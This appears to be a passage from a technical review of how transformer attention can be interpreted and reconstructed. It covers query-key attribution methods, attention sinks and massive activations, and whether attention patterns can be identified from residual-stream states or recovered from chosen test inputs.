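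In this case the model makes the comparison in the attention scores, and the result is which head attends. Someone with only the states could find a "plausible" or "discordant" feature one layer later and predict the answer from it, but they wouldn't know that the model had compared two positions inside a head without first working out the colour of a banana. However, the evidence comes from a few prompts in one model, and the researchers labelled the features themselves.

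### Similar states, opposite attention

Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends to positions whose states are unlike the state at the position it attends from. In a sentence they wrote, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi and not to Modrić, who played for Real Madrid. From "Europe", it attended to Zambia, the only country in a list that wasn't European. Without M, a researcher might guess that a head attends to positions with similar states.

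They tested this on 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, when one of them was in another. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

They then compared countries and cities using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. A country and its own cities had a mean similarity of +0.17 in the residual stream. The mean similarity between the head's queries for countries and its keys for their own cities was −0.47, after subtracting the average query and the average key. For cities in other countries, it was +0.01. The head therefore suppresses attention to a country's own cities rather than favoring foreign ones, and the foreign city gets most of the attention that remains.

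Similarity between states therefore predicts the wrong direction for this head, though it would often predict the right one for a copying head. The states alone don't show which kind of head is using them, so Luger and colleagues needed the head's queries and keys, or the weights to compute them, to find the change of sign.

In their other example, a text about a trip to Zambia, the head gave 87 per cent of its attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. Neither the text nor the attention pattern explains why. Query-key attribution showed that the strongest feature pair was an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambian feature at "a". An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written the Zambian feature at "a".

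When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08, and with "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, it fell to 0.10. The other 51 African countries gave a median of 0.27, so a foreign country usually draws more attention than a matching one, but 0.87 was unusually high. Here the residual-stream state at "a" contained a clue that was in neither the text nor the head's attention pattern. Luger and colleagues don't think they have fully explained the head, since many of its strongest examples fit the rule poorly or have nothing to do with places.

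Luger and colleagues also re-examined one of the heads that had picked the answer to the multiple-choice question. None of its strongest examples in ordinary text were multiple-choice questions. It also attended to the relevant content in sentiment labels and in dialogue, and each case used different features. These features look unrelated in the residual stream, where the "correct answer" feature is nearly perpendicular to other features that mark content as relevant, but the head's key weights map them close together, which makes them alike under M. Their best guess is that the head has one general job, identifying what the model is about to repeat, but they don't have a description precise enough to test on every example.

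### Working from queries and keys alone

Query-key attribution depends on a trained set of features and on the weights. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, use only the queries and keys a head produces, which is the kind of data that Ko and colleagues' plug-in saves.

The researcher first chooses a property to look for, such as belonging to the category the prompt asks about. They collect many queries q, each with a key k+ from a position that has the property and a key k− from one that lacks it. They then compute

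ΔC = average of q (k+)^T − average of q (k−)^T

Each average is a matrix that records how the coordinates of queries and keys vary together. If the two sets of keys differ only in the chosen property, everything else contributes equally to both averages and cancels in their difference, ΔC. A singular value decomposition of ΔC then finds the directions in which queries and keys encode the property, and counting the large singular values gives the number of directions it takes up.

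In Llama-3.1-8B, Lee and colleagues studied heads that find items of a requested category in a list. Each of five categories, such as fruits or vehicles, took up one direction. When the researchers swapped two items' key components in those five directions, much but not all of the attention moved from one item to the other.

They also gave the model lists of statements such as "the jam is in box Z" and asked which box held the jam. Some heads located the box partly by its place in the list, using two or three directions, and partly by the word "jam", using nine or ten. Swapping both sets of components between two boxes moved most of the attention, more than swapping either set alone. Swapping components along random directions had almost no effect.

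Because the score is linear in the query, the researchers could also calculate how much of each score the known directions explain. The remainder shows when an explanation is incomplete. But the method finds only what the researcher already suspects. In a toy model with two hidden properties, it recovered the right number of directions only when the head had room to represent both separately.

### Accounting for competition and for many heads

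Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, addressed the competition between positions. Their method, ACC++, also expands the score, but doesn't need a trained set of features. It splits each state by which earlier head or feed-forward block wrote it, and splits M into its singular vectors, which serve as channels. Each combination of a component and a channel is a candidate explanation. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) gives some reason to expect these channels to be meaningful, because in a trained toy model, a single pair of features contributed to attention through only one channel.

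ACC++ then removes candidates in order of their estimated effect until the attention share falls below a threshold. It recalculates the softmax over the whole row each time, so a candidate counts only if it raises one position's score relative to the others. Replacing an earlier version's linear approximation with this recalculation reduced the average graph from 688 nodes and 7,086 edges to 87 nodes and 215 edges on a task in which Gemma-2 2B has to work out who received something.

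Smaller graphs aren't necessarily readable. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal and checked whether the description fitted the signal's strongest examples better than random ones. By this fairly lenient test, 63 per cent of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models.

Attention is harder to explain when several heads may share one job, because no single head's scores then explain it. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, looked for such sharing in the weights of a small four-layer model. They broke each weight matrix into many simple pieces, chosen so that the model needs only a few of them on any input. One head would usually be labelled a previous-token head, since it puts about 60 per cent of its attention on the preceding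 token. But removing a single piece of the query weights sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head of that layer that had attended there strongly, while removing any other query piece made no noticeable difference. The labelled head is therefore only the strongest contributor to something the whole layer does.

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained features that could each move information through any mixture of a layer's heads. When they restricted every feature to one head, they needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a version of GPT-2 trained to use sparser attention. Explaining 90 per cent of the typical connection between two features took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions in this version than in the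 original.

Luger and colleagues suspect that functions are shared across heads, but they know of no confirmed case in a real language model where a behavior can't be understood from any single head but becomes clear when several are viewed together. Bushnaq and colleagues' result isn't quite such a case, because attention to recent tokens is easy to recognise in a single head.

### Replacing the attention layer

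If heads are the wrong units, researchers can try to train better ones. Jermyn and colleagues' features, called multi-token transcoders, reuse the model's own attention patterns, so they show what information moves and between which positions, but not why. The researchers also tried to reproduce these patterns from simple pairs of query and key features, but couldn't match them closely with a reasonable number of active pairs. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the match they did achieve, and adding more features barely improved it.

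In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) got further with Lorsa, a replacement layer that learns its own attention patterns. For each layer of Pythia-160M, they trained about 6,000 small heads to replace the original 12. At most 64 are active at any token. Each can write in only one direction, which makes its effect easy to describe. One handles induction for the word "you" and corresponds about equally to two of the original heads. About a quarter of the new heads similarly correspond to several original heads.

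In Llama-3.1-8B, the new heads also split up the work of arithmetic. On "36+62=", three of them carried the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that all three respond to.

A Lorsa head's attention scores still come from comparing whole queries and keys, so they need expanding too. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced a public tool that does this for Qwen3-1.7B. It combines Lorsa with transcoders for the feed-forward blocks and lists the pairs of features behind each head's attention. Unlike the graphs with frozen patterns, its graphs can explain an edge between two positions. However, the explanation is for the replacement model and applies to the original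 only if both work in the same way.

The methods differ widely in the access they require.

| Method | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|
| Programs that predict patterns | The text and the patterns |
| Attribution graphs with frozen attention | States, patterns and the model's weights |
| Query-key attribution | States, features trained on them, and the query and key weights |
| Contrastive covariance | Queries and keys from carefully matched positions or prompts |
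| ACC++ | The separate output of every earlier head and block, and the query and key weights |
| Decomposing the weights | All the weights |
| Multi-token transcoders | States and patterns |
| Lorsa | States before and after the attention block |

Lorsa is the only one of these that a researcher could train from residual-stream states alone, if the software exposes the state between the attention block and the feed-forward block. It is trained to match the attention layer's output, not where the original heads attend. Even a very accurate Lorsa layer may therefore attend to different positions from the original model.

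## Whether attention sinks can be read from residual-stream states

A researcher may be able to find attention sinks by reading the residual stream, without training a replacement layer such as Lorsa. Sinks usually coincide with massive activations, which are extreme values in a few coordinates of the residual-stream state at a few positions. Sinks also received most of the attention in Oskin's census, so locating them would recover much of the attention pattern.

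Sinks are the best case for inferring attention from residual-stream states. In ordinary Llama-style models, the states usually show which token is the sink, but not which heads use it. Changes to a model's design or training can also produce either sinks or massive activations without the other.

### How large sinks and massive activations are

The first token is the most common sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, also lists strong delimiters and words that carry little meaning. It defines a sink as a token that gets a lot of attention but contributes little, so a token that attracts attention because it holds the answer is not a sink.

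The simplest measure is the average share of attention that goes to the first token:

sink share = average of A_i1 over all reading positions i ≥ 2, all heads and all softmax layers

In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) leave out i = 1 because the first token can attend only to itself. If every head spread its attention evenly over a text of 128 tokens, the sink share would be about 3.5 per cent. In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) measured 55 per cent in GPT-2, 64 per cent in Pythia-410m and 68 per cent in Llama-3-8B on texts of that length. Rizwan and colleagues cite Qiu and colleagues, who measured an average of 46.7 per cent in a model with 15 billion parameters, with one layer reaching 83 per cent.

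A common definition of a massive activation requires a coordinate to exceed 100 in absolute value and be at least 1,000 times the median size in its layer. Small models show the same pattern at lower values, so *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) drops the thresholds and takes the largest coordinate. But some coordinates are large at every position, and *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) treats these as a separate phenomenon. To find a sink, a researcher therefore has to look for values that are extreme at one position compared with the others.

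### From a spike to a sink

Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced a four-step process by which massive activations, which they call spikes, lead to attention sinks in Llama and Qwen models.

1. **An early feed-forward block creates the spike.** In Llama 2 7B this happens in the second of 32 layers, and in Qwen3 8B in the seventh of 36. For each coordinate that spikes, the block's output is roughly λ(s · x)², where x is the normalized state, s is a fixed direction and λ is a large number set by the weights. The spiking coordinates share nearly the same s, so they grow together and in nearly fixed proportions.
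2. **The residual stream carries the spike forward.** Middle blocks write values 100 to 1,000 times smaller into those coordinates. Near the end of the network, one or a few blocks write matching values of the opposite sign and cancel the spike, so a researcher who saves only the final states won't see it.
3. **Normalization makes spiked states nearly identical.** It divides a state by its root mean square, which the spike dominates, so everything else in the state shrinks to almost nothing.
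4. **Some heads attend to the result.** A nearly constant state gives a nearly constant key. Heads whose queries align better with this key than with other tokens' keys attend to the spiked token, whatever the text is about.

The spike is so selective because the first step squares s · x. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, a normalized state has length 64. If its cosine similarity with s is 0.8, (s · x)² is about 2,600. If the similarity is 0.05, (s · x)² is about 10.

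The first token reliably reaches this direction because it attends only to itself. Attention therefore applies the same linear map to it in every prompt, and that map turns its state towards s. Sun and colleagues tested every token in the vocabularies of seven models in first position. In each model, more than 98 per cent of tokens spiked there, but they rarely spiked elsewhere. Full stops and line breaks can spike too, because they attend mostly to themselves in early heads.

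An invented example with four coordinates shows the last two steps.

| Token | State | After normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Spiked token | (1000, −500, 3, 1) | (1.79, −0.89, 0.01, 0.00) |
| Another spiked token | (2000, −1000, −2, 4) | (1.79, −0.89, 0.00, 0.00) |
| Ordinary token | (3, 1, −2, 1) | (1.55, 0.52, −1.03, 0.52) |

Suppose the ordinary token can attend to the first spiked token and to itself, and the head's M has a single nonzero entry, −2, in row 1 and column 2. The scores are 2.77 for the spiked token and −1.60 for the ordinary one, so the spiked token gets 99 per cent of the attention. If the entry is +2, the scores change sign and the spiked token gets 1 per cent. The states are the same in both cases. They can suggest which token is a sink, but which heads attend to it depends on the query and key weights.

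The weights also determine how much a sink contributes. In *KVSink*, Su and Yuan (2025) found that sink tokens in an early layer of Llama-2-7B had short value vectors, which limit a sink's influence, and unusually short keys. The keys still produced high scores because they pointed in much the same direction as other tokens' queries. Normalized states all have about the same length, so the weights must make these vectors short, and someone who saw only the states would have no reason to expect this.

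### Finding the sink token

Engineers already use states to find sinks. Serving software often stores keys and values at low precision to save memory, but it usually exempts the first few tokens because errors there do the most damage. In one prompt, Su and Yuan found sinks at the first and fifteenth tokens of Llama-2-7B, and the states had extreme values at the same positions. A rule that exempts only the first few tokens would miss the second sink. Their method instead predicts sinks from the extreme values, and preserved the model's performance better than the fixed rule. In models that process images and text, *Don't Deceive Me* (2025) similarly labels a token as a sink if certain coordinates of its normalized state exceed a threshold.

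The coordinates to check vary between models, even those that differ only in their random seed. McClendon and colleagues compared three training runs of Pythia-410m. The three largest coordinates at the sink were 357, 130 and 966 in one run, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. The sink's position also varied between runs. But within a trained model, the coordinates were stable across ten unrelated passages, so a researcher with read access could find them from a small sample of text.

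A sink also gives the heads' outputs at different positions a common component, because every position that attends to the sink receives the same vector, scaled by how much attention it gives the sink. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, looked for this component in a Qwen model with about a billion parameters. The main direction of variation across positions often matched the attention that sinks received, far more closely than chance would predict. However, they identified the component using attention patterns and took the head outputs before the projection that writes them into the stream. Neither the patterns nor those outputs are available with residual-only access.

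### Timing and clamping

If spikes cause sinks, the spikes should appear first. Li compared the layer where the first token's largest coordinate increases most with the layer where attention to that token increases most. The spike came two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia-410m, and in the same layer in Llama-3-8B.

In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the feed-forward block of layer 7 in Qwen3-4B creates the spike and that strong sinks follow. But attention in layer 7 already somewhat favours the first token, and the spike can't cause this because a layer's attention block runs before its feed-forward block. Shi and colleagues think the first token's state already points in a fixed direction when that attention block runs. If so, a method that looks only for extreme values would detect the sink slightly too late.

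Li also tested causation directly by clamping the three largest coordinates, either to zero or to their median, at every layer boundary.

| Model | First-token attention, normal | First-token attention, clamped | Loss, normal | Loss, clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.547 | 0.550 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.640 | 0.713 | 3.4 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.675 | 0.049 | 3.2 | 14.1 |

Clamping three random coordinates instead raised the loss by at most 0.18. Without the spike, the sink in Llama almost disappeared, while attention to the current and previous tokens barely changed. The freed attention spread over the rest of the text. So the spike causes the sink in this model. In GPT-2 and Pythia, the sink survived without the spike, so other information in the states or the position encoding must be enough to sustain it.

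Li attributes the difference to architecture. Llama uses RMSNorm and rotates all of each query and key, while GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm, and Pythia rotates only part of each vector and GPT-2 none. The comparison can't establish that architecture is the cause, because the three models also differ in size and training data. The test also used only eight sequences, and sinks in GPT-2 and Pythia might depend on coordinates that Li didn't clamp.

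The loss rose sharply in all three models. A researcher who could edit residual-stream states but not see attention patterns would have learned that these coordinates matter, but could easily have concluded that clamping them removed the sink everywhere.

### When sinks and spikes come apart

Spikes don't have to cause sinks for sinks to be read from states, as long as the two occur together. Sun and colleagues tested this by training Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing one part of the design or training at a time. Their sink ratio is the percentage of heads whose average attention to the first token exceeds a set threshold, so it isn't comparable with the sink shares above.

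| Change | Sink ratio | Largest coordinate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| The same, but normalizing only queries and keys on input | 42.0% | 92 | 10.0 |
| A bounded function of each coordinate instead of normalization | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| A gate on each coordinate of a head's output | 4.5% | 202 | 10.0 |
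| One gate per head | 6.4% | 186 | 10.1 |
| One gate shared by all heads | 31.2% | 316 | 10.2 |
| Fixed gates that ignore the input | 42.2% | 1,922 | 10.1 |
| Training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |
| Training loss only on positions 2,048 to 4,096 | 1.2% | 7,193 | 10.6 |

A gate multiplies a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, usually computed from the current state, so the head can write almost nothing no matter where it attends. When each head or coordinate has its own gate, sinks and spikes both nearly vanish, so a researcher who looked for spikes in these models would correctly conclude that they have few sinks.

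However, the size of a model's largest spike doesn't reliably show whether it has attention sinks. The model with a bounded function in place of normalization has a slightly smaller largest coordinate than the gated models (153 against 186 and 202), yet its sink ratio is the highest in the table. The last model has a spike nearly twice as large as the unmodified model's, but almost no sinks.

Other experiments also show that attention sinks and massive activations can occur without each other. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* reports a study of a synthetic task in which replacing the Adam optimizer with plain gradient descent removed massive activations but not sinks. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, Vemula (2026) cites a result in which sinks disappeared but massive activations remained after 1 was added to the softmax denominator, which lets a head's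 attention weights sum to less than one.

Rizwan and colleagues report gating results for their own models of about a million parameters and cite Qiu and colleagues' results at a larger scale. These figures are sink shares, and the value for the largest coordinate is an average over layers.

| Model | First-token share | Largest coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 billion parameters, no gate | 46.7% | 1,053 |
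| 15 billion parameters, gated | 4.8% | 94 |
| Small softmax model | 31.6% | 75 |
| Small softmax model, gated | 26.1% | 36 |
| Small model with mostly linear attention | 18.3% | 98 |
| The same, with attention residuals | 20.2% | 39 |

In the large model, the largest coordinate and the first-token share both fell by about 90 per cent. A gate shared by all heads also reduced the largest coordinate but left the first-token share at 30.1 per cent.

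The small gated model had a smaller spike than the ungated version but no clear reduction in its sink. The ungated version's share ranged from 9 to 46 per cent over three training runs, a spread much larger than the difference between the two versions. Gates also take training time to close. They averaged 0.69 in the small model after 1,500 training steps, compared with 0.12 in the large one.

Attention residuals, which weight earlier outputs instead of simply adding them, cut the largest coordinate in the small models by more than half but had no clear effect on the sink. Both models that used mostly linear attention failed to learn their task, so this is weak evidence.

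Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals*, found the opposite when they added attention residuals to a pretrained Llama-3.2-1B and continued training. The largest value in the states rose from under 5 to as much as 28. The baseline figure is low given the spikes that others find in Llama models, so they may not have measured the raw residual stream. Sinks also appeared stronger in a few attention maps, but they reported no overall measurement.

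Developers have started to use these designs. Kim and colleagues note that Qwen3-Next includes output gates. Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, combines gates, attention residuals and linear attention. Rizwan and colleagues say that it uses linear attention in 69 of its 93 layers, and that its technical report gives benchmark scores but no measurement of its sinks. Without patterns or weights, a researcher couldn't assume that a spike in such a model means what it does in Llama.

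### What sinks are for

The most common explanation is that a head attends to a sink when it has nothing useful to read. Its attention weights must still sum to one, so it puts most of the weight on a token whose value vector is short, which adds very little to the residual stream.

Luo and colleagues give a bound that makes this precise. Suppose the sink's vector has length at most c0, and every other token's vector extends at least c1 in some common direction. If the sink gets share p, the head's output extends at least (1 − p)c1 − p c0 in that direction. For the output to have length at most δ, we need

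p ≥ (c1 − δ) / (c0 + c1)

With c1 = 1, c0 = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, the sink must receive at least 73 per cent of the attention. But the assumption of a common direction is strong, because vectors that point in different directions can cancel without a sink.

Gating provides the best evidence for this explanation. Gates that respond to the input give heads another way to write nothing, and sinks mostly disappear. Fixed gates can't shut off a head's output only for particular inputs, so sinks remain.

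Rizwan and colleagues changed only the training objective of their small softmax model. The first token received 31.6 per cent of attention when the model had to predict every token, but 4.9 per cent when it had to predict only the final answer. The model answered about as well in both cases. This adds support for the idea that sinks form when heads must produce an output at many positions where they have little to read. The largest coordinate also fell, from 75 to 26, but only the attention patterns show that the sink went away.

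Sun and colleagues propose a more specific version, in which sinks help heads concentrate on nearby text. They observed that heads with sinks otherwise attend mostly to nearby tokens, and that sinks become rare when training excludes predictions from short contexts. Making either observation requires attention patterns. The residual-stream states would have been misleading, because their spikes grew as the sinks became rarer.

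Another explanation, from Barbero and colleagues, is that sinks prevent over-mixing. Each attention layer mixes information from different positions, and over many layers this could make all the states alike. A head that gives most of its attention to a token with a short value vector mixes in little information. A researcher can measure from the states alone whether they become more alike, but needs the attention patterns to show that sinks prevent this.

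Li's measurements bear on this indirectly. Li treated each attention pattern as a matrix that mixes positions and calculated how much repeated mixing could amplify the differences between positions. In 86 per cent of heads in GPT-2 and Pythia and 99.7 per cent in Llama, amplification was significantly lower than in patterns with the same shares shuffled within each row. Clamping Llama's spikes removed both the sink and this damping. But over-mixing makes differences disappear, and limiting their growth doesn't necessarily preserve them. Li's calculation also leaves out the value-output maps and the feed-forward blocks, so it doesn't show what happens to the actual states.

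Shi and colleagues tested whether a trained model needs its attention sink. They set some coordinates of the first token's state to zero before each attention block, starting with those that normalization scales up most. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, masking a tenth of the coordinates weakened the sink and slightly raised the average score on five benchmarks, from 64.4 to 64.9. Masking all of them lowered the average to 37.9. The intervention requires only write access to the states, but showing that the sink weakened requires attention maps. Masking every coordinate also removes whatever else heads read from the first token, so the drop isn't due only to losing the sink.

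A model can depend on its sink even if models in general don't need one. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, several models with few sinks or small spikes predicted text as well as the unmodified model. They conclude that spikes and sinks occur together mainly because of a side effect of architecture: the usual placement of normalization lets large values build up, then turns them into a convenient constant key.

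Vemula tested whether massive activations arise because one stream has to serve as both working memory and final answer. Vemula gave models of 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected stream for the answer, but massive activations formed again there. In the larger model, they were 7 times the median coordinate, compared with 28 times in a standard transformer, but were more concentrated on the first token. Vemula takes this as evidence that models need massive activations. Yet normalizing queries and keys in an ordinary model also reduced them to about 7 times the median, with no clear loss in performance. Vemula measured only states, so the experiment doesn't show whether attention sinks also formed again.

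Spikes may also have a role in training that has little to do with how the finished model works. Many later positions attend to a sink, so their gradients accumulate there, and normalization reduces those gradients in proportion to the size of the token's state. A large state therefore protects the sink from excessive updates. McClendon and colleagues removed large coordinates one at a time and found that the gradient's size multiplied by the state's size stayed nearly constant, as this account predicts. They also cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues that weakened the gradients flowing through the value vectors. Massive activations shrank, but sinks persisted. In that experiment, the sink seems to cause the spike during training, even though removing the spike from a finished Llama model removes the sink.

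## Reconstructing attention when the query and key weights are withheld

Massive activations can show which token is a sink, but not how each head divides the rest of its attention. Without the query and key weights, a researcher has to work backwards from the heads' outputs to get the full pattern. This is impossible for a single text of ordinary length, because many patterns produce the same output. With many chosen inputs, a researcher can in principle recover the weights and calculate the patterns from them, although the proofs so far cover only simplified models.

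### One head and one text

Suppose a head reads from three positions, and its value-output map turns their states into the numbers 1, 2 and 3. If the head writes 2, it may have read only from the second position, with attention shares (0, 1, 0), split its attention between the first and third, (0.5, 0, 0.5), or divided it equally among all three, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Any shares of the form (t, 1 − 2t, t), with t between 0 and 0.5, give the same output. The softmax never produces a share of exactly zero, but a head can come arbitrarily close to the first two patterns.

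This example has three unknown shares and only two equations, since the weighted sum must be 2 and the shares must sum to one. A real head outputs a vector, which supplies more equations, but Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that there can still be too few to determine the shares. If a head's value vectors have d_v coordinates, its output gives at most d_v independent equations, and the sum of the shares gives one more. When a token reads from more than d_v + 1 positions, its shares can therefore change in at least one direction without affecting the output. Every share is positive, so a small enough step in that direction keeps them all positive and produces another valid pattern.

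A head's output and its 64-coordinate value vectors no longer determine a unique attention pattern from the 66th position onward. At the last token of a 1,000-token text, the attention shares can vary in at least 935 independent directions without changing the output.

The output still limits which patterns are possible. If the head in the example writes 2, the second position's share could be anything from 0 to 1, but if it writes 2.9, the third position's share must be between 0.90 and 0.95. The output therefore constrains the pattern fairly tightly when a head concentrates on one token with a distinctive value vector, but very little when the output is near the middle of the value vectors.

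In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021), Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues objected that the proof considers how a head uses its shares but not how it computes them. A head computes its table of scores by multiplying queries by keys, so the table's rank can't exceed the number of coordinates in a key. An alternative pattern counts only if the head could have produced it from such a table.

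Bhardwaj and colleagues tested whether an attention head could produce alternative patterns that leave its output unchanged. They trained a small classifier on film reviews and took reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. For each review, they built 1,000 such patterns for one head and calculated the attention scores each pattern would need. The matrix of scores always had a rank above 64, the highest the head could produce. Attention is therefore more identifiable than the original theorem suggests. However, they generated the alternatives at random, and a random matrix almost always has a high rank, so the experiment doesn't rule out other alternatives that the head could produce.

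A researcher with residual-only access has a harder problem, because the states contain only the sum of all the heads' outputs. Suppose a layer has 32 heads, the model's states have 4,096 coordinates, and a token reads from 8,192 positions. Each head has 8,191 free shares, since the last share follows from the others, so there are 262,112 unknowns. The change in the token's state gives only 4,096 equations. Even if the researcher knew W for every head, the shares could vary in at least 258,016 directions without changing the state. In this layer, the unknowns outnumber the equations whenever the token reads from more than 129 positions.

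### Effective attention

Part of an attention pattern may have no effect on the head's output. Brunner and colleagues suggested removing that part and called the remainder effective attention. It is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that still produces the head's output.

In the example, all three patterns have the same effective attention, (1/7, 2/7, 3/7). These weights give the right output, because 1/7 × 1 + 2/7 × 2 + 3/7 × 3 = 2, but they sum to 6/7 instead of one. Effective attention can also be negative, which makes it hard to read as a division of attention. *On explaining with attention matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) proposed a version called efficient attention, which always sums to one.

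| Actual pattern | Output | Effective attention | Efficient attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 2 | (0.14, 0.29, 0.43) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) |
| (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 2 | (0.14, 0.29, 0.43) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) |
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 2 | (0.14, 0.29, 0.43) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) |
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 1.03 | (0.07, 0.15, 0.22) | (0.82, 0.33, −0.15) |

Naim and Asher also argue that efficient attention can never be negative, but the last row is a counterexample.

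Both measures depend only on the value vectors and the head's output, so a researcher can use these to calculate both without seeing the attention pattern. For the same reason, neither measure can show which pattern the head used. The second position in the example gets an effective weight of 0.29 whether its attention weight was 1 or 0.

Effective attention is more useful for finding attention that has no effect. Brunner and colleagues calculated it for BERT, a model in which tokens attend in both directions, on Wikipedia extracts of up to 128 tokens. Effective and ordinary attention were identical for texts of up to 64 tokens, the number of coordinates in BERT's value vectors, and their correlation fell as texts grew longer than that. Earlier researchers had found that heads in BERT's middle layers attend heavily to the token that separates sentences. Effective attention showed neither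 this peak nor the sharp peak on punctuation in the last layers. That fits the usual account of attention sinks, since a token whose value vector is zero gets no effective attention, however much ordinary attention it receives.

### Recovering the weights from chosen inputs

The attention pattern changes with every input, but M and W stay the same, so a researcher who can choose the input states can recover both matrices. *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for a layer with one head that takes d + 1 inputs, where d is the number of coordinates in a state. The paper calls these inputs "probes", but "test inputs" is clearer here because "probe" is also the name for a kind of classifier.

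1. **Find W with single-token inputs.** A lone token can attend only to itself, so its share is 1 whatever M is, and the head writes W x. Testing d independent states gives the whole of W.
2. **Find the pattern for one short input.** This input has d + 1 tokens, whose states are the zero vector and a vector of length 1 along each coordinate axis. If W has full rank, only one set of shares can produce each token's output, and solving linear equations gives those shares.
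3. **Turn the shares into scores.** The softmax makes the ratio of two shares equal to the exponential of the difference between their scores:

   ln(A_ij / A_ik) = s_ij − s_ik

The zero vector always scores 0, so comparing another token with it gives that token's score directly. The score between two coordinate axes is a single entry of M.

For example, suppose that states have only one coordinate. A single token with state 1 produces an output of 1, so W = 1. The researcher then supplies two tokens with states 1 and 3, and the second token's output is 1.5. The values are 1 and 3, so the shares must be 0.75 and 0.25. Their ratio is 3, so the first position's score is higher by ln 3, or about 1.10. The reading token has state 3, so the two scores are 3M and 9M. Setting 3M − 9M equal to 1.10 gives M = −0.18.

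The researcher can now calculate the pattern for any other input. If a third token with state 2 reads from states 1, 3 and 2, the scores are −0.37, −1.10 and −0.73, and the shares are 0.46, 0.22 and 0.32. Infinitely many patterns would give the same output of 1.76, but M determines which one applies.

Brunner and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out because it treats the shares in every row of every pattern as separate unknowns. In the model, all the shares come from one matrix, M, so each new text adds equations without adding unknowns. For a head with 64-coordinate queries, keys and values in a model whose states have 2,880 coordinates, M has rank at most 64 and therefore only 364,544 free numbers. Each reading position can supply up to 64 equations, so about 5,700 positions could supply enough to match the number of unknowns. Matching that number doesn't guarantee a unique solution,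 but the comparison explains why longer texts help when solving for M and hurt when solving for the shares separately.

### Separating the heads in a layer

With several heads, single-token inputs reveal only the sum of their W matrices. Sarangi and colleagues separate the heads with inputs of three tokens, whose states are q + tv, q and q. Here q and v are fixed vectors, and the researcher varies the number t. When one of the tokens with state q reads, a head gives the first token a share of

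e^(tg) / (2 + e^(tg))

where g = q^T M v. Each head has its own M and usually its own g, so its share changes with t at its own rate. With t = 1, a head with g = 1 gives the first token 58 per cent of its attention, and a head with g = 3 gives it 91 per cent. With t = 2, the figures are 79 and 99.5 per cent. No combination of these curves reproduces a curve with a different g, so the summed outputs at enough values of t reveal what each head contributes.

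For a stack of attention layers with h heads each, Sarangi and colleagues prove that

d(2h + 1) + 1

test inputs are enough, provided the researcher sees the states at every depth. With 4,096 coordinates and 32 heads, that comes to 266,241 inputs. They consist of 4,096 single tokens, 135,169 triples and 126,976 inputs of 129 tokens. The longest inputs have 129 tokens because each head has 128-coordinate value vectors, and 129 is the greatest length at which Brunner and colleagues' equations can still fix one head's pattern. The whole set contains about 17 million tokens, roughly as many as a hundred or more novels.

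The number of inputs doesn't depend on the number of layers, because the researcher records what enters and leaves every layer. If only the final output is visible, the bound in the same paper is twice the number of free parameters plus one, or about 4.2 billion inputs for 32 layers of this size. Both figures are upper bounds, so fewer inputs may be enough.

The proof for several heads shows that the data determine the layers for almost all possible weights, but it doesn't provide a dependable way to calculate them. Sarangi and colleagues suggest using an optimizer to fit each layer's weights to the recorded states, but caution that it may not find a perfect fit and that the theorem doesn't limit how badly an imperfect fit would do on new inputs.

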